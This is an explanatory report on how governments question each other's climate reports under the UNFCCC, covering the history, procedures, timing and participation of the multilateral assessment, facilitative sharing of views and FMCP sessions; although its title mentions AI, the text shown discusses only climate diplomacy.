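# How governments question each other's climate reports under the UNFCCC, and what similar sessions could add for AI

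## What are the sessions, and why did governments agree to them?

The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) is the 1992 treaty under which nearly all the world's states negotiate about climate change. Its members, which include the European Union, are called Parties. Parties send the treaty's secretariat regular reports on their greenhouse gas emissions and their efforts to cut them, and appointed experts check those reports. Since 2014, other governments have also questioned the reporting government, first in writing and then aloud in a public meeting that the secretariat webcasts. These peer question sessions take place at the twice-yearly meetings of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation (SBI), the standing UN body that tracks how Parties carry out the treaty.

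The sessions have come in three forms. Developed countries went through multilateral assessment (MA) and developing countries through the facilitative sharing of views (FSV). Since June 2025, both groups have taken part in the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress (FMCP), which the Paris Agreement of 2015 created for all its Parties. The questioners cannot impose a penalty or order a policy change in any of the three.

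### From pledge to question

For the years up to 2020, developed countries pledged economy-wide emission targets, while developing countries listed "nationally appropriate mitigation actions", a looser category in which each country chose what to include. Under the Paris Agreement, every Party writes its own nationally determined contribution (NDC) but has no legal duty to achieve it. For that reason, van Asselt, Weikmans and Roberts (2019), in *Pocket Guide to Transparency under the UNFCCC*, count reporting among the few ways to tell whether governments do what they pledged.

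A country's reporting duties depend on whether it is listed in Annex I of the convention, which names the countries that counted as developed in 1992. All others are non-Annex I Parties. *Transparency requirements under the Paris Agreement and their (un)likely impact* (Weikmans, van Asselt and Roberts, 2019) describes how widely the two groups' duties differed from the start. Annex I Parties must submit a long "national communication" every four years and an inventory of their emissions every year. Non-Annex I Parties follow looser guidelines with no fixed timetable, and they must submit a national communication only if developed countries pay the full cost of preparing it. The question sessions use newer reports that are submitted every two years: the biennial report from developed countries, the biennial update report from developing countries, and now the biennial transparency report (BTR)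 from all countries. The least developed countries and small island states may file at their discretion.

A team of experts then reviews the report. Governments nominate the experts, many of whom are officials, but the experts serve in a personal capacity and are supposed to keep politics out of the review. For a developed country, they may work from home, meet in one place or visit the country, and the government can respond before the review report comes out. The other Parties ask their questions only after this, when they have both the country's report and the experts' findings.

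| | MA | FSV | FMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Annex I Parties | Non-Annex I Parties | All Parties to the Paris Agreement |
| Pledge in question | Emission target for 2020 | Voluntary mitigation actions | NDC |
| Report | Biennial report, first due January 2014 | Biennial update report, first due December 2014 | BTR, first due December 2024 |
| Expert stage | Technical review | Technical analysis | Technical expert review |
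| Official manner | "Rigorous, robust and transparent" | "Non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty" | Facilitative, and otherwise close to the FSV |

The split between the first two columns goes back to the founding of the treaty. Developing countries were wary of intrusive review in 1992, and the first conference of the Parties agreed to in-depth reviews only for Annex I Parties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 widened the split by setting emission targets only for developed countries and letting expert reviewers refer unresolved problems to a Compliance Committee.

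### The quarrel at Copenhagen

By the late 2000s this arrangement left some very large emitters almost unexamined. Parties had argued about it in Bali in 2007, and the dispute nearly caused the talks to collapse in Copenhagen in December 2009. *Performing accountability* (2021), a study of the first FSV sessions, describes the two positions. The United States, with its domestic politics in mind, insisted that developing countries, especially China, open their climate actions to international scrutiny. China and India objected to outside "verification" of their voluntary actions.

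On the last scheduled day of the conference, US President Barack Obama told delegates that without a way to review commitments, any agreement would be "empty words on a page" (*Remarks at a Plenary Session of the United Nations Climate Change Conference*, 2009). He said the United States would help raise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020 only as part of an accord that included such a review, but conceded that the review need not be intrusive or infringe on sovereignty. China had also been shifting its position. Its vice foreign minister, He Yafei, offered explanations "in a voluntary fashion" and said China could consider international dialogue if it was not intrusive and did not infringe on sovereignty (Reuters, *China welcomes 100 billion U.S. climate fund but says talks remain critical*).

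Both governments had said the process should not be intrusive. The negotiations that followed suggest they still disagreed about whether outsiders would only hear a country's account or also assess it. An Indian negotiator described those negotiations in a recollection published by Harvard's Belfer Center. He had agreed with He Yafei beforehand to refuse any text that lacked a clause on respect for national sovereignty. When the leaders met without an agreed wording, Obama sent their negotiators to a corner of the room to find one. The Indian negotiator suggested "international discussion", which the Americans vetoed. They also vetoed "international consultations", because they wanted a reference to "assessment", so he offered "analysis" instead.

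Negotiators settled on the phrase "international consultations and analysis". The Copenhagen Accord pairs it with a promise of guidelines "that will ensure that national sovereignty is respected" (text reproduced by Brazil's science ministry, MCTIC). Developing countries would measure and verify their own actions at home, report the results every two years, and then submit to the consultations.

Obama interpreted this broadly. In *The President's News Conference in Copenhagen, Denmark* (2009), held that night, he compared the process to the World Trade Organization's reviews of its members' progress on their commitments, and said it would show who was meeting their obligations and who was not. He acknowledged that nothing in it was legally binding. *Performing accountability* distinguishes two parts of accountability: answerability, which means having to explain one's conduct to others, and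 enforceability, which involves sanctions. The United States got a promise of answerability and gave up on enforceability, at least for the time being.

A small group of leaders had written the accord outside the official negotiating texts, and some developing countries called the process undemocratic. After a closing session of nearly 13 hours, the conference only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009) records. Negotiators still had to turn the promise, a four-word phrase, into a procedure that all Parties would adopt.

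### The bargain at Cancun and the rules from Durban

Two Asian governments made much of the public case for the idea in 2010. Singapore's senior minister, S Jayakumar, noted in *Remarks by Senior Minister S Jayakumar on MRV and ICA* that developed countries had expert reviews but did not have to face consultations with other governments. He argued that if questioning by peers was a good thing, it should apply to everyone, and that it should stay technical and respectful.

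India went further and drafted a scheme. Its environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, proposed consultations every two or three years for countries that produced more than one percent of world emissions, with a far stricter regime for developed countries, according to Global Issues' *India Ups Ante with Offer for Binding Targets* (2010). The American envoy, Todd Stern, spoke approvingly of the draft. Ramesh told reporters that it was "basically meant to break the logjam" and that the United States would not agree without progress on transparency, Insurance Journal reported (2010).

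The Cancun Agreements of December 2010 settled the outline of the process. They brought the main elements of the Copenhagen Accord, including consultations and analysis, into the formal UN process, as the think tank C2ES notes in *COP 16 Cancun*. Weikmans and colleagues describe the exchange behind this, in which developed countries accepted more transparency about the money and other support they gave, and developing countries accepted more scrutiny of their actions. The Agreements left out Ramesh's one-percent threshold and covered all developing countries, with leeway for the poorest and for small islands.

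A year later, at Durban, the Parties wrote the rules in UNFCCC's *Decision 2/CP.17* (2011), and the wording reflects a compromise over the Copenhagen quarrel. Developed countries undergo "international assessment and review", and developing countries undergo "international consultation and analysis". Experts *review* a developed country's report and *analyse* a developing country's. Other governments then *assess* the developed country but *share views* with the developing country. The Americans had wanted the word "assessment" with China in mind, but the rules applied it to the United States and not to China.

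The two tracks differ in more than vocabulary. The developed-country track is meant to examine progress towards a target and make countries' efforts comparable. The developing-country track has the milder aim of making actions and their effects more transparent, in a way that is "non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty", and its rules exclude discussion of whether a country's domestic policies are appropriate. A developing country also gets three months to comment on the experts' draft, which the experts finish in consultation with that country. The SBI can forward conclusions about a developed country to other UN climate bodies, but for a developing country it only notes the experts' summary report. The Parties also allowed for a stricter process for developed countries later, since any revision of those rules was to take account of a future compliance regime for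 emission targets.

Developing countries did not get everything they had sought. Experts review the climate finance that a developed country provides, but finance is not on the list of things that other Parties assess in the MA. *Performing accountability* finds that the two sessions have a similar set-up, in which a government presents and its peers ask questions, with the SBI chair presiding. The tracks differ more in the steps before the session, in how much each group must report and how strictly the experts check it. Answering questions at all was new for China, India and other developing countries. Weikmans and colleagues call the FSV the first time that developing countries had come under any kind of public scrutiny in the climate regime.

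### One session for everyone

Five years after Cancun, the Paris Agreement replaced the two tracks with one. Under the "enhanced transparency framework" in Article 13, all Parties file the same type of report, go through the same technical expert review and answer questions in the same session. This was partly because the pledges had changed. One track had covered binding or at least economy-wide targets, and the other a mix of voluntary actions. Once every country was to write an NDC, there was less reason to keep the tracks separate, and the Cancun rules had already brought the two groups' duties closer together.

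Countries still differed in capacity, and the agreement deals with this through what it calls "built-in flexibility". A developing country decides for itself whether it needs flexibility, but the detailed rules that Parties adopted at Katowice in 2018 allow it only on specified points about the scope, frequency and detail of reporting and review. Developing countries can therefore use easier terms within the common system, whereas before they had a separate system.

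The merged session kept nearly all of the FSV's restraint. Under Article 13.3, the framework must work in a "facilitative, non-intrusive, non-punitive manner", respect national sovereignty and avoid undue burdens. *Performing accountability* finds this strikingly similar to the FSV's mandate. The clause omits the Durban ban on discussing whether policies are appropriate, but it also omits the words "rigorous" and "robust" from the developed-country track. Weikmans and colleagues expect the design to produce no judgment on whether an NDC is ambitious enough, or even on whether a country is achieving it.

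The levelling mostly extended the gentler treatment to everyone. Developed countries gained a common reporting duty that includes China and India, and they are now also covered by the safeguards that China and India had fought for. However, the expert stage is a "review" for everyone, and the FMCP covers developed countries' obligations to provide support, which the MA list had left out. The secretariat has described the FMCP in both gentler and stricter terms. UNFCCC's *New Era of Climate Transparency Begins at June Climate Meetings* (2025) calls it "a dialogue, not a review", while UNFCCC's *Procedural summary report on the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress* (2026) says it aims to promote transparency and accountability.

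### Timeline

The FSV and the FMCP overlap. The rules call for an FSV workshop for every developing country with a biennial update report and a finished expert summary, and the last of those reports were not due until 2024. The UNFCCC calendar therefore lists a twentieth FSV workshop in June 2026, a year after the FMCP began.

- **December 2014:** developed countries face the first MA, in Lima.
- **May 2016:** the first FSV workshop takes place in Bonn.
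- **November 2024:** Parties hold the last MA, in Baku.
- **June 2025:** the first FMCP session takes place in Bonn.

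## How does a session run, and what may be asked?

The FMCP's rules are the last eleven paragraphs of the Katowice rulebook, UNFCCC decision 18/CMA.1 (chapter VIII of its annex). They provide for a written phase on an online portal, followed by a public meeting called a working group session. They leave many details open, including how much time each country gets. The SBI Chair and the secretariat decide these before each round, and they changed the format as the number of countries grew from three at FMCP1 to 37 at FMCP3.

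### The written phase

A country's turn comes as soon as possible after the experts publish their review of its BTR. If the review is still unfinished 12 months after the country submitted its report, the secretariat schedules the country for the next available session. It does the same, in consultation with the government, when a report is more than 12 months overdue. C2ES's *Turning Global Climate Commitments into Implementation* (2026) describes the FMCP as mandatory, with no country exempt, and these provisions, as written, support that description. However, chapter VIII contains no penalty for a government that stays away, and it is unclear what other governments would ask about if there were no report.

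UNFCCC's *Third working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3)* gives dates for the 2026 round, counted back from 8 June, the day the SBI meeting opened.

| Step | Deadline in the rules | FMCP3 |
|---|---|---|
| Portal opens for questions | 3 months before the session | 8 March 2026 |
| Questions close | 2 months before | 8 April |
| Written answers due | 1 month before | 8 May |
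| Answers due from developing countries that need flexibility | 2 weeks before | 25 May |
| Statements and discussion | During the SBI meeting | 10, 12 and 13 June |
| Further written answers | Up to 30 days after | Mid-July |
| Record of the session | Within 1 month | Summary dated 2 July |

Any Party may submit questions. The country concerned must try to answer those that arrive by the deadline (it "shall make best efforts" to do so). Governments can still submit questions after the deadline, but the country can then choose whether to answer.

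Each government nominates the officials who may use the portal. According to UNFCCC's *FMCP Q&A Portal User Guide* (2026), they choose a country and a category from a list, then enter a title and the question. They can see the questions already on file and check whether another government has raised the same point. They cannot change a question after saving it, but the answering country can attach files and revise its reply until the answer period ends, when the portal locks the text. Other Parties can read each answer as soon as the country saves it. The public can read the questions and answers once the secretariat compiles them and posts them on the UNFCCC website, which it must do before the meeting.

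### The meeting

The SBI Chair presides, and the Vice-Chair or Rapporteur fills in if the Chair is unavailable. In practice, the Vice-Chair and Rapporteur ran all the meetings in the first three rounds.

At FMCP3, countries presented in sets of four to six. *Message to Parties to the Paris Agreement*, by the SBI Chair (Gardiner, 2026), announced the same procedure for FMCP4, in Antalya in November 2026, with sets of four or five. Each government speaks for up to five minutes on its progress with its NDC and its policy priorities. After the whole set has spoken, the chair opens a single discussion in which delegates can question any of those countries. Gardiner encourages delegates to ask no more than two questions each time they take the floor.

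UNFCCC's *Information session on the Third Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP3) @SBI64* (2026) explains that a delegation at FMCP3 could name up to five experts to answer questions over a video link, so its specialists did not all need to be in the room. Countries also record a longer presentation in advance. The secretariat posts these recordings online and plays them with subtitles on a screen at the venue, outside the meeting. The rules also let poor countries and small islands go through the meeting as a group.

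If an answer needs checking, or time runs out, the country may reply in writing within 30 days. According to UNFCCC's procedural summary of FMCP3, 42 of the 148 oral questions, addressed to 22 countries, went unanswered in the room for lack of time. The secretariat has since posted follow-up answers from 21 countries.

### What a government may ask

Questions must concern either a country's implementation and achievement of its NDC or its efforts under Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, which covers climate finance. A delegate can therefore ask why a country seems likely to miss its target, but a question about why it did not choose a higher target is much harder to fit under "implementation and achievement".

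The basis for questions is the relevant part of the BTR, the expert review report and anything else the country chooses to provide.

The country that receives a written question also judges whether it is in scope. It may reply that it considers the question outside the FMCP, and the government that asked has no way to contest this under chapter VIII. Delegates have no formal right to declare oral questions out of scope during the session, but they have no duty to make best efforts to answer them either, and follow-up answers are optional.

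Gardiner advises governments to put detailed technical questions in writing and keep the meeting for policy. The secretariat counts questions about data gaps, methods, assumptions and the use of flexibility as technical. Its examples of policy questions cover a country's experience and difficulties in implementing its NDC, its measures to cut emissions, and how it organises the work across its institutions. This is only advice, so delegates can still ask about an emissions inventory during the meeting.

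Only governments may ask questions. Registered observers, such as environmental groups and research institutes, can attend in person, and anyone can watch the webcast. Gardiner's letter is slightly confusing because she explains the two-question limit as a way to let more "Parties and observers" participate, but her appendix reserves questions for the Parties.

Sessions are held entirely in English, under the organisers' practical arrangements rather than chapter VIII. For the FSV, UNFCCC's *Message to Parties* (2024) said there would be no interpretation into the other official UN languages. Under the two older tracks, a government could file its report in any official UN language but still had to discuss it in English. Canada posted its recorded presentation for FMCP3 in French as well, which the format allows but does little to encourage.

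### What comes out at the end

The secretariat publishes a record for each country within a month. The record includes the questions and answers, the presentation, the video recording, a procedural summary and any additional material from the online platform.

The summary contains no findings or recommendations. For FMCP3 it lists who represented each country, which governments asked questions, how many they asked and who chaired. The UNFCCC summary of FMCP1 has the same form, and the UNFCCC summary of FMCP2 adds a remark that the written questions were largely technical. Each summary closes with the Chair, or a deputy on her behalf, congratulating all the countries on "successfully undergoing" the process, which is the closest any of them comes to a verdict. The congratulations went to three countries at the first round, nine at the second and 37 at the third.

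Expert reviewers, by contrast, list areas where a report should improve, which they call "recommendations" where the reporting rule is mandatory and "encouragements" where it is not. Governments have these findings when they ask questions, but the findings concern the quality of reporting, and the meeting adds no collective view on either the report or the policies in it.

The SBI does not debate the result either. UNFCCC's *Report of the Subsidiary Body for Implementation on its sixty-fourth session* (2026) records that the SBI "took note" of its Chair's information about FMCP3 at its opening meeting on 8 June. The first delegate asked a question aloud two days later.

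### How the older sessions differed

The rules for the MA and the FSV are in the annexes to UNFCCC decision 2/CP.17, and the secretariat added details in its notices from session to session.

| | MA | FSV | FMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of questions | Emissions under the 2020 target, the assumptions behind it and progress towards it | The biennial update report, but not whether domestic policies are appropriate | Implementing and achieving the NDC; finance efforts under Article 9 |
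| Written answers | "Should endeavour" to answer within two months | "May" answer | "Shall make best efforts" to answer a month ahead |
| Out-of-scope reply | No provision | No provision | Allowed for written questions |
| Appearance | One country at a time | Alone or in a group of up to five | Sets of four to six at FMCP3 |
| Time per country | Varied with the number of written questions | 30 minutes in 2024 | 15 to 22 minutes at FMCP3 |
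| Follow-up in writing | Within two months | No provision | Within 30 days |
| Result | Record, SBI summary report and conclusions | Experts' summary report and record of the session | Record with procedural summary |

The FMCP's wording on written answers is firmer than the FSV's and about as firm as the MA's. In its 2024 notice, the secretariat went beyond the MA rules by telling developed countries that they were "required" to answer. The duty to answer is now stronger than before for developing countries but has changed little for developed countries.

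Governments that ask questions should now get answers earlier. In 2024, countries in the MA had until 5 June to send written answers for a session that began on 7 June. Answers for that year's FSV workshop could arrive as late as 31 May, five days before the workshop. Under the FMCP, most answers are due a month before the session, and even the flexible deadline is two weeks before. This gives delegates time to read a reply, see what the country avoided answering and prepare a follow-up question for the meeting.

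One advantage of the MA over the FMCP was its flexible timing. The secretariat used the number of written questions a country received to estimate how long its assessment would need, so a country that attracted a lot of interest got a longer slot. At FMCP3, every set of countries had 90 minutes.

UNFCCC's *Revision of the modalities and guidelines for international consultation and analysis*, a decision from the 2022 climate conference, keeps the FSV's 2011 rules in use and asks the SBI to consider a review by 2028. At the June 2026 SBI meeting, Ecuador answered questions from other governments under two sets of rules, in the twentieth FSV workshop (with Niger and Seychelles) and in FMCP3.

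### Time per country

FMCP1 dealt with Andorra, Guyana and Panama in two hours. UNFCCC's *Reflection session on FMCP led by SBI chair* (2025) gives the secretariat's timings. Questions and answers took 54 minutes, recorded presentations 29 and opening statements 13. The other 24 minutes went to the official opening and closing (18) and to procedure and transitions (6). Each country therefore had an average of 32 minutes, including 18 for questions and answers.

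This was close to the FSV's timetable, under which each developing country had 30 minutes in 2024: a two-minute introduction, a ten-minute recording and 18 minutes of questions. FMCP2 also averaged half an hour per country, with nine countries in four and a half hours according to UNFCCC's *Second working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP2)*.

But the secretariat expected 25 to 40 countries in later rounds. It calculated that, at the FMCP1 rate, 25 countries would need two and a half negotiating days and 40 would need four. The SBI does not have that much time to spare, because its November 2025 meeting in Belém lasted six days and had to cover all its other business too.

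To save time, the recorded presentations were moved out of the meeting and the questions were pooled. Each set of countries now gets 90 minutes, with 30 for statements and 60 for discussion. Each country gets about 22 minutes in a set of four and 18 in a set of five. One set at FMCP3 had six countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Mexico and Uruguay), which left 15 minutes for each. The eight sets covered 37 countries in four three-hour meetings, an average of 19 to 20 minutes per country. At the FMCP1 rate, they would have needed nearly 20 hours instead of 12.

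Between FMCP1 and FMCP3, the total time per country fell from 32 minutes to under 20, and the time for questions and answers fell from 18 minutes to an average of 13. Presentations lost more time than questions did, so the share of time spent on questions rose from 56 percent to about two-thirds. Still, 13 minutes is not much for questions and answers on a national climate policy. The FMCP3 schedule allowed an average of a little over three minutes for each question and its answer, which helps explain why so many answers had to follow in writing.

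These averages are less meaningful for any one country because countries share discussion time. China shared its hour with Bhutan, the Maldives and Uzbekistan, and delegates could have spent most of it on China. Germany, however, was in a set with Austria, Belgium, Denmark and Ireland, all wealthy countries with long reports. How the secretariat groups countries can therefore affect how much questioning a large emitter faces.

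Time pressure is unlikely to ease. By mid-November 2026, 140 Parties had submitted a first BTR and 80 had gone through the FMCP, according to the UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). The draft failed to win consensus at the Antalya conference, as UN climate chief Stiell acknowledged in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026). The next reports are due at the end of December 2026. The SBI meets twice a year, or four times in each two-year reporting cycle. If the same 140 Parties file again, it will have to take about 35 of them per meeting to keep up, so a session the size of FMCP3 looks more like the normal load than a peak.

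### The informal dialogues

Alongside the formal meeting, the secretariat organises voluntary, informal dialogues for delegates who want to talk for longer. Chapter VIII does not provide for these dialogues.

The first dialogue took place straight after the FMCP1 meeting, in a two-hour slot listed in UNFCCC's *First working group session of the Facilitative, Multilateral Consideration of Progress (FMCP)*. The secretariat used a "World Café" format, in which people move between small groups. Andorra, Guyana and Panama each had a group, and some 60 delegates talked with them for an hour in 20-minute rounds. That was slightly more time than the formal meeting gave to questions. The published schedule for FMCP2 shows no dialogue.

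At FMCP3 the dialogues filled two lunch breaks of two hours each, in a lounge at the conference centre. Each country under questioning stayed at its own table while other participants moved around. A bell rang every five minutes to signal that people could change tables, but someone with a specific interest, such as how a ministry collects its transport data, could stay at one table as long as they liked. The secretariat put out cards with suggestions for starting a conversation.

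A delegate may well speak more freely over lunch than on a webcast. But outsiders learn very little about what governments tell each other in these informal conversations, because the record that the secretariat must publish covers the written questions and the formal meeting. Gardiner refers readers to a photo album on Flickr for "reflections" from the June 2026 dialogues.

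## Which countries take part, and which ask the questions?

Over the first three rounds of the FMCP, 49 Parties answered questions and 35 asked them, but only 19 did both. The other 30 that answered, including France, Indonesia, Mexico and Switzerland, asked no questions, either in writing or aloud. Nine delegations, fewer than one Party in twenty, wrote 340 of the 563 questions (60%).

These figures come from the secretariat's records. The UNFCCC summaries of FMCP1, FMCP2 and FMCP3 name every government that asked a question, but they give only the total number of questions, not how many each government asked.

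### Who has answered, and who is missing

Countries take part in the order in which their reports are submitted and reviewed, as C2ES's *Harnessing the FMCP* (2025) notes, so the early rounds consisted largely of governments that had reported promptly. The EU and four of its member states made up more than half of the participants in FMCP2, which also included Côte d'Ivoire, Kazakhstan, South Africa and Switzerland. FMCP3 was the first round with many large emitters, among them Brazil, China, Germany, Indonesia and Japan. Of its 37 countries, 20 were non-Annex I Parties.

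FMCP4 took place in Antalya in November 2026. The SBI closed its meeting there on 14 November (Kung, 2026, *Cop 31 presidencies outline mode of work for final stretch of talks*), so the secretariat has until mid-December to publish the record with the question counts. According to the UNFCCC draft cover decision, 80 countries in total had gone through the FMCP. Of these, 49 did so before Antalya, which leaves 31 for FMCP4.

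*'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) traces the draft's failure to a dispute over whether the text should mention a transition away from fossil fuels. The failure had nothing to do with these figures. Chatterjee and Kung write for Third World Network, an advocacy group, and put most of the blame on the EU. Others may assign the blame differently, but the count of 80 does not depend on who was at fault.

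Eighty countries took part over four rounds, an average of 20 per round. According to C2ES, the secretariat estimated that 20 to 30 would have to take part at each meeting to finish a two-year cycle in good time, so that average was at the bottom of the range. The pace was also very uneven, with 68 of the 80 countries taking part in the last two rounds.

The same draft lists 112 expert reviews and 140 first BTRs, so about 28 countries were still waiting for their review. About 32 others had a finished review but had not yet faced questions. The Paris Agreement has some 195 Parties, so more than 50 had filed nothing almost two years after the deadline. *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework*, an October 2026 brief from the University of Maryland's Center for Global Sustainability, counted 138 reports and described this as a solid start.

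Some of those 50 or so governments are least developed countries or small island states, which don't have to report. C2ES suggests that a country without a BTR could answer questions about an older document, such as a national communication. No least developed country answered questions in the first three rounds, though three of them (the Gambia, Malawi and Nepal) asked some.

Of the 19 member countries in the G20 group of major economies, 14 had answered questions by June 2026. The other five were India, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United States, though some of them may have answered later in Antalya. India, Saudi Arabia and South Korea had questioned other countries. Russia neither asked nor answered questions in the first three rounds, but UNFCCC's *Second multilateral assessment (MA) working group session of the fifth cycle* lists it among 15 countries due for assessment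 under the older process in June 2024.

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the Paris Agreement, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. It was still a Party during FMCP1 and FMCP2 but neither asked nor answered a question at either, and by FMCP3 it had lost the right to ask.

The FMCP has therefore gone without a government that used to be among the most active questioners. *Performing accountability* finds that the EU, the United States and New Zealand asked the most questions at the first four FSV workshops, in 2016 and 2017. The Americans still asked questions at the November 2017 workshop, five months after President Trump first announced that the country would leave the Paris Agreement. The announcement did not affect their right to take part, because the FSV comes under the 1992 convention. But their participation suggests that a government hostile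 to the Paris Agreement can still question others, and that the US silence in 2025 went beyond such hostility.

### How many questions each country gets

| | FMCP1 (June 2025) | FMCP2 (November 2025) | FMCP3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties answering | 3 | 9 | 37 |
| Written questions | 47 | 111 | 182 |
| Delegations that wrote | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Written questions per Party answering | 15.7 | 12.3 | 4.9 |
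| Written questions per delegation that wrote | 5.9 | 15.9 | 26.0 |
| Oral questions | 21 | 54 | 148 |
| Delegations that spoke | 15 | 21 | 24 |
| Oral questions per Party answering | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Twelve times as many countries answered questions in the third round as in the first, but one fewer delegation wrote questions. As a result, the average country received less than a third as many written questions at FMCP3 as at FMCP1.

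The regular questioners wrote far more questions than before, an average of 26 each for FMCP3 compared with about six for FMCP1. They had about a month to write them both times, but many more countries to cover at FMCP3. The average questioner sent each country about two written questions at FMCP1 and 0.7 at FMCP3, so the questioners must have passed over some countries altogether.

Two other things may have kept the number down at FMCP3. Five of the seven delegations that wrote questions (Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) were also answering in that round, and some of the same officials probably did both jobs. The sixth was the EU, which may see little point in questioning its own member states, and they made up ten of the 37 countries.

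According to the UNFCCC page for the session, four countries received no written questions: Bhutan, Latvia, Lithuania and Uruguay. But delegates raised points with all four in the meeting, and the countries later posted replies. *At COP31, a Little-Known Process Could Help Hold Countries Accountable* (Cogswell, 2026) names Lithuania among the countries that had to explain their progress towards their 2030 targets.

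Oral questions fell less steeply, from seven per country to four. Shorter meeting slots explain part of this drop, but they cannot explain the fall in written questions.

FMCP1 is also a weak baseline. Only three countries took part, all small, and they probably attracted extra attention because they were the first to go through a new process. FMCP2 is a little better, with nine countries and almost as many questions per country.

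The MA helps check whether large rounds must have fewer questions per country. UNFCCC's *Second round of Multilateral Assessment* counts 217 questions asked aloud and 332 submitted in writing. The "round" in the title is a single session, not a whole cycle of assessments. It was held in Bonn on 4 and 5 June 2015, and 24 developed countries answered questions. The first session, in Lima, covered another 17.

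The 24 countries at the MA's second session, in Bonn, received an average of 13.8 written and 9.0 oral questions each. That is about 23 per country, the same as at FMCP1, while the average at FMCP3 was nine. A session with many countries can therefore attract a lot of questions about each one. The sessions are not fully comparable, because every country answering in Bonn was a developed country with an economy-wide target, and other governments may have found more to ask about them than about Bhutan or Uruguay. The United States was also still active in the UN climate process at the time.

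These averages don't show how the questions were spread across countries. An average of nine could mean that every country got nine questions, or that China got thirty and the Maldives very few. The second would arguably be a better use of limited time. The averages also don't measure the quality of the questions, and one precise question about a missed target may be more useful than ten about inventory software.

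### Who writes and who speaks

Canada, the EU, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United Kingdom have submitted written questions in every round. Australia has done so twice, and Denmark and the Netherlands once each. South Korea is the only one of the nine outside Annex I, and it is a wealthy country.

So no other developing country asked a written question in the first three rounds. This is a little surprising for FMCP3, where 17 Annex I Parties were answering, because most of them provide the climate finance that developing countries had long wanted scrutinised.

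A wider group of Parties asks questions in the meeting than in writing. Non-Annex I Parties made up eight of the 15 questioners at FMCP1, eight of 21 at FMCP2 and ten of 24 at FMCP3. Seven delegations asked questions aloud at all three meetings: the EU, Japan, Malaysia, New Zealand, Saudi Arabia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Of these, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia never submitted written questions.

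The EU makes questioners hard to count. Its delegation submits written questions on behalf of 27 governments, so the written count understates how many governments have a part in the questions. France and Italy, for example, are more involved than the lists suggest. In the meeting, individual member states often speak as well as the EU, so the oral count probably overstates how many separate points of view there are. At FMCP3, the EU and seven of its members made up a third of the 24 questioners.

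For comparison with the period before the Paris system started, *Performing accountability* uses coded transcripts of the first four FSV workshops. It finds that 34 countries asked questions, 12 of them developing countries. Among the developing countries, China asked the most, followed by India and Brazil. Only the EU, Japan, New Zealand, the United States and China asked questions at all four workshops. Developing countries also tended to question their neighbours, as when Chile asked Mexico or Malaysia asked Vietnam.

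The share of questioners that are developing countries has hardly changed since then, if developing countries are defined as non-Annex I Parties. They made up 16 of the 35 questioners in the first three FMCP rounds. The study's coding list for the FSV also names 35 questioners, including the EU, and 15 of them are non-Annex I Parties. The study itself reports a lower figure for the FSV, 12 of 34, apparently because it used a narrower definition of developing countries.

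The countries that make up that share have changed more. In 2016 and 2017, Sudan was the only least developed country to ask a question, and Sudan and South Africa were the only African countries to do so. Small islands asked hardly any questions. At the FMCP, the Gambia, Malawi and Nepal have asked questions, and so have Belize, the Cook Islands and Samoa. Five of those six spoke at FMCP3.

The largest developing countries have asked questions less often. China asked questions only at FMCP1, Brazil only at FMCP2, and India at both. None of the three asked any at FMCP3, where China and Brazil were themselves answering questions. Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru asked questions in the early FSV workshops but not in the first three FMCP rounds. Three rounds are too few to call this a trend, and whether a country asks questions could depend on one delegate's travel plans.

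### Why governments stay silent

Nobody seems to have asked delegations why they stay silent. *Performing accountability* suggests several possible reasons and calls for more research. The pattern of who writes questions, who speaks and who does neither makes some of these reasons more plausible than others.

Lack of staff may explain why some governments don't submit written questions. A government that wanted to question all 37 countries at FMCP3 in writing had a month to read their reports and the expert findings, and it might have only two or three people working on all of the climate negotiations. An oral question takes less work to prepare, since a delegate can respond to a statement heard a few minutes earlier. This is consistent with Samoa and Malawi having asked questions orally but not in writing. But lack of staff doesn't explain why China, India and Brazil, which have plenty of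 officials, haven't written any questions either, while New Zealand, with about five million people, has done so every time.

Clashes with the negotiations are another possible reason. South Africa complained in 2017 that the FSV workshops ran at the same time as political talks, which made it hard for smaller delegations to attend. The problem persisted at FMCP2, which fell on the last day of the SBI's meeting in Belém, when delegates are usually trying to finish their texts. According to the UNFCCC summary, 46 Parties took part, less than a quarter of the agreement's membership, and 18 of them neither asked nor answered a question. C2ES has proposed scheduling the sessions for maximum attendance, as the annual conference does for national leaders' and ministers' statements.

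A better timetable might raise attendance at the meeting, but it would do little to increase participation in the written phase, which the fewest governments use. Written questions are due well before the meeting, when no negotiations are taking place.

Holding the sessions only in English may affect who asks questions more than the literature suggests. Of the ten non-Annex I Parties that asked questions at FMCP3, seven have English as an official language: Belize, the Cook Islands, the Gambia, Malawi, the Philippines, Samoa and South Africa. No Spanish-speaking country, and no developing country with French as an official language, asked a question in any of the first three rounds. But Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Spain all asked questions at the early FSV workshops, which were also in English. Working in a foreign language makes asking harder, but it evidently does not prevent a government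 that wants to ask from doing so.

The remaining possibility is that many governments do not much want to ask questions. The Center for Global Sustainability describes the lack of attention from governments and civil society to the public stage as the main shortfall of the first reporting round. Cogswell also finds that the FMCP has received relatively little attention. Low priority is the only one of these explanations that fits both large and small countries and both the written and oral phases. But it comes close to restating the problem, because it does not explain why Japan and New Zealand care about the sessions when Mexico and Switzerland apparently do not.

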